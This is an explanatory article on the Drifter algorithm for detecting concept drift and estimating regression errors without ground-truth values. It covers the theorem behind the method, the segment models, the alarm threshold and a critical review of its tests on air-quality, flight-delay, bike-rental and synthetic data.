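# Kai Puolamäki and colleagues on detecting concept drift and estimating regression errors without ground truth

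## What can be known about a regression model's errors when the true values are missing?

Regression analysis is a family of statistical and machine-learning methods for predicting a numerical quantity from other quantities. A regression model might predict the price of a flat from its floor area and age, or the concentration of carbon monoxide in street air from the temperature and the voltage of a cheap sensor. The model's inputs are its covariates, written together as x, and the true value of the quantity it predicts is the ground truth, y. A developer fits the model to training data that contain both x and y, then applies it to new data that usually contain only x, since people mostly need such models when y is hard to obtain. The user therefore does not know how far off the predictions are, and may keep using a model long after it has become unreliable.

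*Detecting virtual concept drift of regressors without ground truth values* (2021) proposed Drifter, an algorithm that warns the user when this has probably happened. Emilia Oikarinen, Henri Tiittanen, Andreas Henelius and Kai Puolamäki developed it at the University of Helsinki. They first released it in October 2019 as a preprint, *Estimating regression errors without ground truth values*, with Tiittanen as first author. They submitted the work to *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in May 2020, and the journal accepted it in January 2021. The two texts share the theorem, the algorithm and the table of results, and are best read as one piece of work. The preprint surveys more of the earlier detectors, while the journal version discusses the limitations more fully. The journal version's title also makes a narrower claim, because covariates give only limited information about errors.

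### Error on new data

The generalization error of a model is its error on data outside its training set. Oikarinen and colleagues measure it as root mean square error (RMSE). For a model f and a dataset D of n data points,

RMSE(f, D) = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]² )

If a model misses the prices of three flats by 1, 1 and 4 thousand euros, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 16, their mean is 6, and the RMSE is the square root of 6, or about 2.4 thousand euros. This is higher than the plain average of 2 thousand euros because squaring gives large misses extra weight. Each error depends on a true value yᵢ, so the RMSE can't be computed without those values.

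Textbooks describe ways to estimate the error in advance. In cross-validation, the developer splits the training data into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. The developer can also compute a confidence interval around each prediction or, for a Bayesian model, a probability distribution over the possible values of y. Both approaches are valid for new data only if it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

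Sensor calibration, an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, shows how this condition fails. Suppose technicians put a cheap carbon monoxide sensor next to an accurate reference instrument for a summer, fit a model that converts the sensor's signal into a concentration, and then use the sensor alone through the winter. Cross-validation on the summer data may estimate the summer error well, but it tests the model only on summer days, because all five parts of the data come from summer. A confidence interval does somewhat better, since for a straight-line fit it widens as the covariates leave the familiar range. But the widening reflects only uncertainty about the line's slope and height. The calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear in the cold, where the sensor may respond quite differently.

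Such failures are common in the field. Rudnitskaya (2018), in *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues*, explains that a calibration can become invalid when the sensors change gradually with use, the composition of the samples changes, or someone replaces a sensor. Recalibrating often costs too much because it takes many reference samples. Benjamin, Coffey and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Environmental Extrapolation in Low-Cost Carbon Monoxide and Fine Particulate Matter*, found that the systematic error of calibration models for cheap air sensors grows outside the range of the training data. The random error also grows when pollutant concentrations rise above those in the training data.

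### Real and virtual drift

Researchers call a change over time in the distribution that produces the data concept drift. Oikarinen and colleagues use the term more strictly and count only changes that raise the model's error. For the main division they follow a widely used survey by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*. It rests on the fact that the joint distribution of covariates and true values splits into two factors:

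p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), describes which covariates occur and how often, and a change in it is called virtual drift. The second factor, p(y | x), describes the distribution of true values for given covariates, and a change in it is called real drift.

Suppose the model of flat prices was trained mostly on flats of 40 to 80 square metres. If the agency starts listing flats of 150 square metres and the relationship between floor area and price stays the same, the drift is virtual. It does harm only if the model predicts the prices of large flats poorly. If the agency keeps listing the same kinds of flat but all prices rise by a fifth, the drift is real, and nearly every prediction is too low.

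Both factors can also change together, which Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) list separately as mixture drift in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. An ageing sensor usually causes mixture drift because it returns a different voltage for the same air, which changes both the distribution of voltages and the relation between voltage and concentration.

### Why covariates alone cannot reveal real drift

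Real drift that leaves p(x) unchanged cannot be detected without ground truth, even in theory. Suppose the model is f(x) = 2x, and in the training data y equalled 2x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. New data then arrive with the same p(x). If nothing else has changed, the RMSE of f is still about 1. If y now equals 2x + 5 plus the same noise, the RMSE is about 5.1, the square root of 5² + 1². A monitor without access to y uses only the model, the training data and the new covariates. These can be identical in both cases, so the monitor's output would be too. If the user wants an alarm whenever the RMSE reaches 3, the monitor must either miss the drift in the second case or raise a false alarm in the first. A better algorithm or a larger batch of covariates would not help, because the two cases differ only in the values of y, which the monitor never receives.

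Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, demonstrates this limit with an experiment on classification tasks (where y is a category). Each stream had 20,000 data points with a change at the halfway point, and Oda did ten runs for each kind of stream. A detector that compared only old and new inputs found a pure shift in p(x) within 1,000 points and missed every pure change in p(y | x). This result was inevitable, so it adds little to the argument beyond an illustration. The results for Oda's own monitor, which uses true values to detect real drift, are more informative. When those values arrived 1,000 points late, the monitor detected real drift 2,300 points after the change instead of 1,300, while the time it took to detect virtual drift did not change.

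In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even with complete knowledge of the old distribution p(x, y) and the new p(x), one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if further assumptions fix the new p(y | x). Their example has two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs, and new data in which one of the bells contributes a larger share. p(y | x) may have stayed the same, or one class may have become more common while each class kept its own distribution of inputs. Both explanations fit the new p(x), but they imply different error rates for every classifier.

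The usual approach is to assume that p(y | x) has not changed and that the new covariates stay within the range of the old ones. One can then estimate the error by giving more weight to training points that resemble the new data. The sensor in winter violates the second assumption, because the training data contain no frosty days to weight. One can therefore tell from the covariates that a model is being used outside the range of its training data, but the size of its errors there depends on true values that nobody has observed.

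Drift is undetectable without ground truth when p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that in this case x may lack a covariate that would account for the change. For example, flat prices may have risen because interest rates fell, which the data won't show if interest rates are not among the model's covariates. They suggest including more covariates. With the interest rate in x, part of the real drift becomes virtual drift, a change in p(x). Even if the rate was constant during the training period, so that the model could not learn its effect, a monitor could at least detect that it had since changed. However, the user has to guess what is missing and be able to measure it, and the usual sign that something is missing is a run of bad predictions, which can only be identified with ground truth. Oikarinen and colleagues found a case of a missing covariate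 in their own bike rental data.

### The problem the authors set themselves

In Problem 1, Oikarinen and colleagues start with a regression function f, its training dataset, and a threshold σ. They aim to predict whether the generalization error E of f on new data, measured as RMSE, satisfies E ≥ σ. The new data include the covariates but not the true values.

The answer to Problem 1 is a yes or a no for a whole batch of data, and it doesn't identify which individual predictions are bad. The user chooses the error threshold, σ, according to how much error the application can tolerate. Most label-free detectors address a different question. Tan and colleagues, for instance, test whether p(x) differs between a new window of data and a reference window. If p(x) has changed harmlessly, the right answer to their question is yes, but the right answer to Problem 1 is no.

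Taken literally, Problem 1 has no complete solution. Real drift alone can push the error E above σ, and the two worlds above show that no method can then give the right answer reliably. Methods can still address the part of the problem where the error rises along with a change in the covariates, which is the part named in the journal title.

### Earlier detectors

Most research on concept drift concerns classifiers, and much of it assumes that the true values arrive soon after the predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues cite one of the few detectors built for regression, by Wang and colleagues (2017). It also trains several models on subsets of the data, but it needs ground truth to weight them. Detectors that don't need ground truth fall into two groups.

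One family of detectors monitors only the covariate distribution p(x). HDDDM, a typical example, builds a histogram of each covariate in the reference data and in the new data, and signals drift when the average distance between the histograms grows too large. Because HDDDM ignores the model, it works with any kind of model but also raises many false alarms. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, measured this on six datasets. Halfway through each, they scrambled the quarter of the covariates that mattered least for the classification, which hardly affected accuracy. HDDDM raised twelve alarms in total, all of them false.

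The other family takes the model into account. Sethi and Kantardzic's own detector, MD3, uses the margin of a classifier, a strip along the boundary between two classes where the classifier is least certain. MD3 tracks the share of new data points that fall inside this strip. When the share rises or falls too far from its value in training, MD3 requests true labels for the next stretch of data and retrains the classifier only if those labels confirm a drop in accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which compares the highest and lowest shares so far. In the test with the unimportant covariates, MD3 raised no alarms. On four real datasets of spam, phishing and network attacks, it raised two false alarms, while HDDDM raised seven.

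MD3 can, however, miss drift that occurs away from the margin. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's artificial examples, such drift raised the error rate by 50 percentage points but barely changed the share of data inside the margin. They consider such cases rare in practice. They also write that MD3 tracks changes in p(y | x) indirectly, but it can do so only when those changes also alter p(x). Their main test could not have revealed this limitation, because they created drift by swapping covariate values within a class, which alters p(x).

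The larger obstacle for regression is that a model that outputs a plain number has no boundary between classes and hence no margin. A related detector by Lindstrom and colleagues (2013) compares histograms of a classifier's confidence scores, which an ordinary regression model does not produce either. Probabilistic regression models, such as Gaussian processes, do give an uncertainty for each prediction, and a user can set an alarm for when it grows too large. However, this requires a probabilistic model, and the model already in use may well be of another kind.

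Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a warning that would work for any regression model, including one whose inner workings the user cannot inspect. It had to respond only to changes in covariates that matter to the prediction. To produce it, they trained more regression models on parts of the same training data and measured how far their predictions differed from those of the model in use. For linear models, a theorem connects this difference to the expected error.

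## Why can disagreement between two models reveal their error?

A model fitted to a finite dataset learns some chance patterns in that dataset along with the real relationship. A second model, fitted to other data from the same source, learns the same relationship but different chance patterns. Where training data are plentiful, these patterns mostly average out, and the two models predict nearly the same value. Far from the data, a small difference in slope becomes a large difference in prediction, which anyone with both models can measure without knowing y.

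Oikarinen and colleagues use it to define how far a point x lies from the training data:

d(x) = [f(x) − f′(x)]²

Here f and f′ are regression functions trained on different subsets of the training data. An ordinary distance, such as the number of standard deviations between x and the average training point, would not serve this purpose because it treats all covariates alike. For linear models, Theorem 1 of Puolamäki and colleagues relates d(x) to the error of f.

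### The theorem for linear models

Suppose that the true relationship is y = βᵀx + ε. The first entry of x is always 1, so that the first coefficient in β is the intercept, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ_y². Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way to fit a linear model, chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors on the training data. Fit f by OLS to n data points, and f′ to n′ other points drawn independently from the same distribution. Then, at any given x,

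E[(f(x) − y)²] = (1 + n/n′)⁻¹ · E[(f(x) − f′(x))²] + σ_y²

E is the average over all possible training sets and noise values. The left side is the expected squared error of f, which depends on y. The right side is n′/(n + n′) times the expected squared disagreement, which does not depend on y. The equation holds to leading order, meaning that it omits terms that become negligible as the datasets grow.

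The proof begins by simplifying the coordinates. Shifting or rotating the covariates does not change the predictions, because the coefficients adjust to compensate. One can therefore assume that all covariates except the constant have mean zero and are uncorrelated. The estimated coefficients β̂ then scatter around the true β with covariance matrix Σ/n, where

Σ ≈ σ_y² · diag(1, 1/σ²_x2, …, 1/σ²_xm)  (3)

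and σ_xj is the standard deviation of covariate j. Noise makes the coefficients less certain, while more data or a wider spread of covariates makes them more certain.

The prediction f(x) = β̂ᵀx misses βᵀx by (β̂ − β)ᵀx, which has variance xᵀΣx/n. The noise in the new y is independent of the training data and adds its own variance:

E[(f(x) − y)²] = xᵀΣx/n + σ_y²  (4)

In the difference f(x) − f′(x), the true value βᵀx cancels out. Since the two samples are independent, the variances of the two predictions add up:

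E[(f(x) − f′(x))²] = xᵀΣx · (1/n + 1/n′)  (5)

Solving equation (5) for xᵀΣx and inserting the result into equation (4) gives the theorem.

For example, suppose there is one covariate with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.09, n = 1000 and n′ = 100. Then xᵀΣx = 0.09 · (1 + x²), and the factor in front of the disagreement is 100/1100, or 1/11.

| x | Expected squared disagreement | Disagreement × 1/11 | Noise variance | Expected squared error of f |
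|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00099 | 0.00009 | 0.09 | 0.09009 |
| 2 | 0.00495 | 0.00045 | 0.09 | 0.09045 |
| 20 | 0.397 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.126 |

Between x = 2 and x = 20, the disagreement grows eightyfold but the squared error grows by only 39 percent, because most of the error is noise in the new y. Neither model predicts this noise, so it doesn't affect their disagreement. The developer can estimate the noise variance σ_y² from the training data, but the disagreement won't reveal whether the new data are noisier.

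The theorem also concerns averages over many possible pairs of models, whereas a user has only one pair. At x = 20, the two predictions typically differ by about 0.63, but if the estimated coefficients follow a normal distribution, the predictions of about one pair in eight will differ by less than 0.1 there by chance. This is a good reason to compare f with several other models.

### Models that share training data

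Drifter compares the full model with segment models, each trained on one continuous stretch of the full model's training data. The samples are not independent, so the proof does not apply. Oikarinen and colleagues postulate that the relation also holds for subsets of the same data. Neither their article nor the preprint, *Estimating regression errors without ground truth values*, derives this, but for OLS it follows from their equations by a short calculation.

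Suppose that f′ uses n′ of the n points behind f. The noise in those points affects both fits, so the errors in their coefficients are correlated. The covariance between β̂ and β̂′ works out to Σ/n, the same as the covariance matrix of β̂ itself. The difference between the two sets of coefficients therefore has covariance Σ/n′ + Σ/n − 2Σ/n, and

E[(f(x) − f′(x))²] = xᵀΣx · (1/n′ − 1/n)

The theorem still holds, with the factor n′/(n − n′) in place of n′/(n + n′). In the example, the factor becomes 1/9, and the expected squared disagreement at x = 20 falls from 0.397 to 0.325. The disagreement shrinks further as the segment gets longer and reaches zero when the segment is the whole training set.

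This calculation assumes that the covariate has about the same mean and spread in the segment as in the full training data. This is often untrue of consecutive data points, since a week of air measurements covers a narrower range of temperatures than half a year. If the covariate's standard deviation within the segment is half as large, the expected squared disagreement at x = 20 is 1.40 instead of 0.325, while the error of f is unchanged. Each segment model then has its own conversion factor between disagreement and error, so the user can't infer the error from the disagreement alone.

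### Irrelevant covariates

Oikarinen and colleagues write that d is insensitive to covariates independent of y, because these do not affect the regression functions. Their equation (5) implies that for OLS this is exactly true only with unlimited data. The true coefficients β do not appear in the equation, so a covariate with a true coefficient of zero contributes to the disagreement just as an important one does. This happens because OLS practically never estimates a coefficient as exactly zero.

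We can see the size of the effect by returning to independent samples and adding to the example a covariate z with mean 0, variance 1 and no influence on y. The full model's coefficient for z will typically be off by about 0.009, and the smaller model's by 0.03. These errors hardly matter while z stays near its usual values. But if z moves from 0 to 20 while x stays at 2, they typically shift the prediction of f by 0.19 and that of f′ by 0.6, and the expected squared disagreement rises from 0.005 to 0.40.

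An alarm in this case would be partly justified, because the expected squared error of f also rises, from 0.090 to 0.126. But if f had 100,000 training points and f′ still had 100, the disagreement would be nearly as large, at 0.365, while the squared error of f would stay at about 0.090. Almost all of the disagreement would come from the mistakes of f′. The claim by Puolamäki and colleagues does hold for models that leave out the covariate, such as decision trees that never split on it.

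### Models that agree on a wrong answer

A more serious problem arises when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose that y = x for x between 0 and 1, and that y stays at 1 for all larger x, as with a sensor that saturates. If the training data lie between 0 and 1, every linear model learns y = x and predicts about 3 at x = 3, where the true value is 1. The relation between x and y has not changed, so this is virtual drift, which a method without ground truth might be able to detect. Without noise, the disagreement between the models is zero. With the noise and sample sizes of the earlier example, and training data spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared disagreement at x = 3 is 0.075. The theorem would convert this into a squared error of 0.097, but the actual squared error is 4.1.

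A model's expected squared error consists of noise, variance and squared bias. Variance is the scatter of its predictions from one training set to another, and bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Disagreement between models of the same kind reflects only the variance. Theorem 1 has no bias term because it assumes that the relationship is linear everywhere, including where there are no training data. If the model family contains the true relationship and that relationship does not change, moving to new data adds only statistical error in the estimated parameters. Steinhardt and Liang, in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, call assumptions of this type restrictive because in practice the family often does not contain the true relationship.

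Comparing models of different kinds helps only partly. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts roughly constant values outside the range of its training data. If it were the full model in the saturation example, it would correctly predict about 1 at x = 3 but disagree with the linear models by 2. If y had kept rising along the line, the disagreement would be the same, but the forest would be wrong by 2.

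Large disagreement is nevertheless firm evidence that at least one model is wrong. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby proved that the average squared error of any set of regression models is at least the variance of their predictions. If two models predict 10 and 14, their average squared error is 4 when the true value is 12, and higher for any other value. The bound doesn't identify which model is wrong, and in Drifter's case it may be the segment model. Krogh and Vedelsby also warn that low disagreement does not imply low error, and that strongly biased networks agree even on inputs outside the training set.

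Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, derived a similar bound for two-class classifiers. If two independently trained classifiers disagree on a share d of the data, their expected error rate is at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2. Disagreement on 18 percent of cases, for example, implies an expected error rate of at least 10 percent. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, because classifiers trained by a method that always produces the same answer never disagree, however often they are wrong.

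Their experiments give some support to using disagreement when training and test data differ. With randomly chosen training examples, the estimate from disagreement was too low, and cross-validation did better. They then had the learning algorithm select the examples it classified with the least confidence, which made the training data harder than the test data. Cross-validation greatly overestimated the error in this case because it tested the classifiers on those hard examples. Disagreement on ordinary unlabelled data gave a much closer estimate. Drift usually has the opposite effect, making new data harder than the old, and a lower bound on the error is then less reassuring.

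### Symmetrization and other theory

Oikarinen and colleagues relate their theorem to the symmetrization lemmas of statistical learning theory, which help to bound the gap between a model's error on its training sample and its unknown expected error on the whole distribution. According to the entry *Symmetrization Lemma* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining (2017), the lemma replaces the expected error with the average error on a second, independent "ghost sample" from the same distribution. For samples of size n with nε² ≥ 2, the probability that some model in the family has a gap above ε is at most twice the probability that some model's average errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

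Drifter resembles Theorem 1 only loosely. Both replace an unknown quantity with a difference between two things that come from separate samples, but the ghost sample exists only in the proof and has the same distribution as the training data. Drifter compares actual models on data whose distribution may have changed.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) use a closer relative of Drifter's indicator, called discrepancy, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, one of the papers that Puolamäki and colleagues cite for symmetrization. Any two models in a family have an average disagreement on the old covariates and another on the new ones. The discrepancy is the largest change in this average across all pairs in the family. One can estimate it without true values. If the family contains the true relationship, no model's expected error can rise by more than the discrepancy.

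In the saturation example, the family of linear models includes the line y = x and the constant y = 1. Their mean squared difference is 1/3 on the training range and 4 at x = 3, so the discrepancy is at least 3.7. This discrepancy would give a warning even where the trained models agree, because it also covers models that nobody would have obtained from the training data. But it would be just as large if y continued along the line and the predictions were perfect. Monitoring the discrepancy would therefore produce many false alarms, which Drifter avoids by comparing only trained models.

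In *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, Puolamäki and colleagues' other reference for symmetrization, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016) extended such bounds to time series in which successive points depend on each other. They divide the series into blocks and treat every other block as independent. This adds a term to the bound, which shrinks as the dependence between distant points fades. Theorem 1 has no such correction, although Drifter's segments come from time series.

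Other researchers estimate the error itself, rather than bounding it, by making assumptions about how models err. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell show that if three classifiers are better than chance and err independently, the rates at which each pair agrees determine all three error rates exactly. For regression, Dror, Nadler and colleagues assume in *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression* (2017) that the models' deviations from the best possible predictor are uncorrelated and that the mean and variance of y are known. They still need a separate estimate of the best predictor's error, which corresponds to the noise term in Theorem 1. In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (2010), Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian can estimate the error of even a single model if the distribution of y is known, for instance from life expectancy tables.

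These assumptions suit Drifter's problem poorly. Its models share training data and may share a bias, as the linear models do in the saturation example, so their errors are not independent. After drift, the user may not know the distribution of y either.

Oikarinen and colleagues call Theorem 1 a theoretical intuition that applies in a special case, and acknowledge that the regression functions in most interesting cases are not linear. Their evidence that disagreement also tracks the error of non-linear models is experimental, though later work derived a bound for Gaussian processes.

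## How does the Drifter algorithm raise an alarm, and how well did it do in tests?

Drifter trains its segment models once, then checks each new batch of covariates against them. Oikarinen and colleagues introduce the procedure with a toy dataset of 15 training points in time order, each with one covariate x and a true value y. The full model, a support vector machine (SVM), fits a smooth curve to all 15 points. The algorithm then receives only the covariates of three new points, A, B and C.

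### From segments to an alarm

Drifter first divides the training data into segments, each overlapping the next by half. In the toy data these are points 1–6, 4–9, 7–12 and 10–15. It then fits a straight line to each segment by OLS. The method assumes that points close together in time tend to have similar covariates, as air measurements from one week do, whereas a random sample from the whole year would mix all seasons. Each line therefore runs close to the SVM's curve on its own segment but may be far from it elsewhere. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut splits a distinctive period and leaves no segment that represents it.

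This differs from the setting of Theorem 1, where both models are trained on data from the same distribution and give similar predictions wherever training data are plentiful. A segment model trained on January data will give different predictions from the full model in July even if there is no concept drift. A large difference from one segment model is therefore little evidence of drift, so Drifter looks for segment models whose predictions are close to the full model's.

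For each segment model fᵢ, it computes the RMSE between the predictions of fᵢ and those of the full model f on a batch of n new points:

RMSE*(f, fᵢ) = √( (1/n) · Σⱼ [f(xⱼ) − fᵢ(xⱼ)]² )

This is the formula for the generalization error with fᵢ(xⱼ) in place of the unknown true value. Suppose the four lines give 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 for the batch of A, B and C. The drift indicator d is the second smallest value, 0.4, which comes from the line for points 10–15. In the original example, that line was also the second closest to the SVM's curve but still far from it, so Puolamäki and colleagues concluded that drift was likely.

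They use the second smallest value because one segment model may come close to the full model by chance. If the new data resemble some period in the training data, the overlap should ensure that at least two segment models fit them. This reasoning fails at the ends of the training data, since points 1–3 and 13–15 each belong to only one segment. Longer segments make the problem worse. When each segment covers half of the training data, there are three segments, and half of the training points lie in only one of them.

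A batch should also be no longer than a segment. A batch that spans several seasons might not match any single specialist, and d would then be large even if every season was in the training data.

To decide how large a value of d is too large, Drifter divides the training data into batches of the same length as the new ones, computes d for each, and sets the detection threshold to

δ = mean(d) + c · sd(d)

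where sd is the standard deviation and c is a constant that the user chooses. The 15 toy points make five batches of three. If their values of d were 0.09, 0.04, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.08, the mean would be 0.06 and the standard deviation 0.023. With c = 5, δ would be about 0.18. Drifter raises an alarm if d ≥ δ, so the value of 0.4 for A, B and C would trigger one.

The error threshold σ does not appear in this formula, so a user who halves σ gets the same δ unless they also change c, and the formula does not show how much to change it. Theorem 1 could convert disagreement to error, but only for linear models under conditions that segment models rarely meet. Oikarinen and colleagues mention that users could instead choose the δ that gives an acceptable balance between false alarms and missed failures on labelled data that the full model has not seen. This ties δ to σ, but the labelled data must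 contain some large errors, because otherwise users cannot measure how often a given δ misses failures.

### Why straight lines make the best segment models

Segment models can belong to any family. Puolamäki and colleagues tried the full model's own family and linear regression, and found that linear segment models consistently did best in accuracy, robustness and running time.

They attribute this to how models behave far from their training data. Random forests predict roughly constant values there, and so do the SVMs in these experiments, which build their curve from bumps centred on training points. If the full model and the segment models all behave like this, their disagreement stops growing as the new data move farther away. A linear model's predictions keep rising or falling, so their distance from a constant prediction keeps growing.

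This makes the alarm more sensitive, but it also changes what d measures. When the full model is a random forest, most of the disagreement far from the training data comes from the slopes of the segment models. The indicator d then works as a distance from the training data that gives more weight to covariates with steep slopes. It will be large there whether the forest is right or wrong, as in the earlier example of the sensor that saturates. For full models that level off, Puolamäki and colleagues suggest that another indicator could be whether the predictions stay the same when the covariates change slightly, but they did not report a test of it.

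Linear segment models also need little computation. With n training points and m covariates, fitting one of k segments by OLS takes on the order of nm²/k steps. Fitting all of them therefore takes O(nm²) steps, a total that hardly depends on the number of segments. In timing tests with up to 160,000 training points and 250 covariates, training was fast and checking a new batch took negligible time.

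### How the authors tested it

Oikarinen and colleagues tested Drifter on three real datasets and one synthetic one. They trained the full model and the segment models on the first half of each dataset and divided the second half into batches of 15 points. They had the true values for the second half, so they could check every alarm.

With no user to choose σ, Puolamäki and colleagues set it to twice the full model's cross-validated RMSE on the training data. They counted a batch with a higher RMSE as drift, but "failing" is a simpler term, since the label depends only on the size of the error and not on its cause. They assigned points to the five cross-validation folds at random. In a time series, this puts almost every test point next to training points from the same hours or days, which tends to make the estimated error too low. They acknowledge that the procedure does not fully account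 for this, but found the estimates reasonable.

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failing batches that raised an alarm. The F1 score combines them as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed failures. The table gives the best result for each combination of data and full model. Its last column, calculated from the same counts, shows what F1 would be if every batch raised an alarm.

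| Data | Full model | Batches | Failing | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | SVM | 244 | 85 | 63 | 22 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.741 | 0.52 |
| Flight delays | Random forest | 1,267 | 16 | 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.786 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic | Linear | 66 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.857 | 0.29 |
| Synthetic | SVM | 66 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.833 | 0.17 |
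| Synthetic | Random forest | 66 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.842 | 0.24 |

### Air quality

The air quality data contain 7,355 hourly records, and the full model predicts carbon monoxide concentration from 11 covariates. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, the sensors were at road level in a polluted part of an Italian city from March 2004 to February 2005, beside a certified analyser that supplied the true values.

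The training data run from March to August and the test data from September to February, so an SVM trained only on spring and summer had to make predictions for autumn and winter. It failed on 85 test batches, about a third of the total. Drifter flagged 63 of these, and it also raised false alarms on 22 of the 159 batches where the model did well. Towards the end of the test period, the alarms stopped and the errors fell again. Puolamäki and colleagues explain that the data had begun to resemble the training data, as one would expect with March approaching.

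The UCI Machine Learning Repository notes evidence of sensor drift as well as concept drift in these data, so ageing sensors, as well as the season, may account for some of the 22 missed failures. The published counts do not separate the two effects.

The test is also weaker evidence because the change was predictable. Anyone who knew that the training data ended in August would have distrusted the model in December. A comparison with an alarm based on temperature alone would have been useful.

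### Flight delays and synthetic data

For the flight data, a random forest predicted the arrival delays of American flights from 84 covariates. Puolamäki and colleagues kept every 150th record to limit the computing time, which left 38,042. Only 16 of the 1,267 test batches failed, and Drifter flagged 11 of them and raised one false alarm. This result is more impressive than the one for air quality, because failures were rare and no simple rule about the season would have found them. However, with so few failures, a recall of 11 in 16 is compatible with a long-run recall between about 41 and 89 percent, if the batches are treated as independent.

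Some batches in the training half also had fairly large errors, and d was high for those too. Drifter may therefore have found unusual batches in the flight data of a kind that also occurred earlier, rather than a change over time. The difference would matter for deciding whether to retrain the model, though perhaps not for deciding when to distrust a prediction.

The synthetic data consist of 2,000 points with five covariates that vary slowly over time. The true value is a sine function of the covariates plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Between points 1,700 and 1,800, the covariates vary five times as widely. This drift is virtual, since the sine function stays the same, but it is harmful because a sine curve is nearly straight close to zero and bends back further out. A model trained mostly on the straight part will predict poorly beyond it.

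Drifter detected the change with all three full models. The stretch covers parts of eight test batches, but 11 batches failed with the linear model and only six with the SVM. At least three of the linear model's failures therefore occurred outside the stretch, and the SVM did not fail on at least two of the batches that overlap it. The same change in the covariates can make one model fail and not another. In that case, a detector that monitors only p(x) would be wrong about at least one of the models.

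### The bike rentals

The bike rental data contain daily rental counts over two years, with eight covariates describing the weather and the type of day. A linear model trained on the first year predicted far too few rentals in the second, when the service had probably become more popular. The RMSE exceeded σ in 18 of 23 test batches, and Drifter flagged none of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues then removed the growth by multiplying all rental counts in the second year by the ratio of the first year's average to the second's. With these adjusted counts, no batch had an error above σ. The model and the covariates hadn't changed, so d was the same for every batch as before. Drifter therefore had to give the same alarms at any given threshold, even though the model failed in 18 batches with the original counts and in none with the adjusted ones. As in the two cases with f(x) = 2x, identical covariates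 went with different errors, this time in a real-life example. The missing covariate is the popularity of the service, and they found the problem only because they had the true rental counts.

The absence of alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because Puolamäki and colleagues set δ above the largest value of d in both versions, so no batch could have raised an alarm. They do not explain this choice, but choosing δ to maximize F1, as they did for the other datasets, would have made little sense for the original counts. When most batches fail, maximizing F1 tends to produce a threshold so low that even ordinary batches raise an alarm. Raising an alarm for all 23 batches would have given an F1 of 0.88, higher than any result in the table, without distinguishing good batches from bad ones.

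There was good reason to avoid such a threshold, but the one they used guaranteed the 23 correct negatives for the adjusted counts. The usual formula with c = 5 would have tested whether Drifter could get these cases right. Each half of the data covers a full year with all its seasons, so a good detector should have raised no alarm on the adjusted counts.

### How far the results can be trusted

For each row of the table, the authors chose the c that gave the highest F1 on the test data. A user cannot do this, because it requires the true values that Drifter is meant to do without. The scores therefore show how well d separates failing batches from others at the ideal threshold, and are an optimistic guide to performance in use. The best c was 7.1 for air quality and 5.7 for flight delays. For the synthetic data it ranged from 1.7 with the linear full model to 17.0 with the SVM.

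However, Oikarinen and colleagues report that F1 was not very sensitive to c, and that c = 5 worked well on the air quality, flight and synthetic data. This is somewhat reassuring, because a range of thresholds will work when failing batches have clearly higher values of d than the rest. But they chose c = 5 using the same test data, so these experiments don't show how well it would work on a dataset that wasn't used to choose it.

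Puolamäki and colleagues also chose the segment length using the test data. For air quality, F1 was between 0.735 and 0.741 with segments from about a week to two and a half months long, and fell to 0.688 with 36-hour segments. For the synthetic data, the shortest segments, of 16 points, gave the best results with every full model. With the linear model, F1 was 0.737 for the longest segments and 0.857 for the shortest, which detected only two more failures. Segments that are too short make the segment models overfit, and segments that are too long make them all resemble the full model. The researchers advise validating the segment length and the threshold for each new dataset, which again requires some true values.

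The article doesn't compare Drifter with any other detector, which is the largest gap in its evidence. It cites the high false alarm rate of methods that monitor only p(x), but doesn't test one on its own data. A later paper suggests that a very simple method might have done quite well on the air quality data. In *Error bounds for any regression model using Gaussian processes with gradient information*, Savvides, Luu and Puolamäki (2024) tested how well large errors can be recognized from a point's distance to the centre of the training data, a measure that ignores the regression model. When they paired a point with a large error and a point with a small one, the point with the large error was further from the centre in 83 percent of pairs. This figure can't be compared with Drifter's F1 of 0.741, because they divided the data differently and judged single points instead of batches. But it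 does make Drifter's success on these data weak evidence for its more elaborate method.

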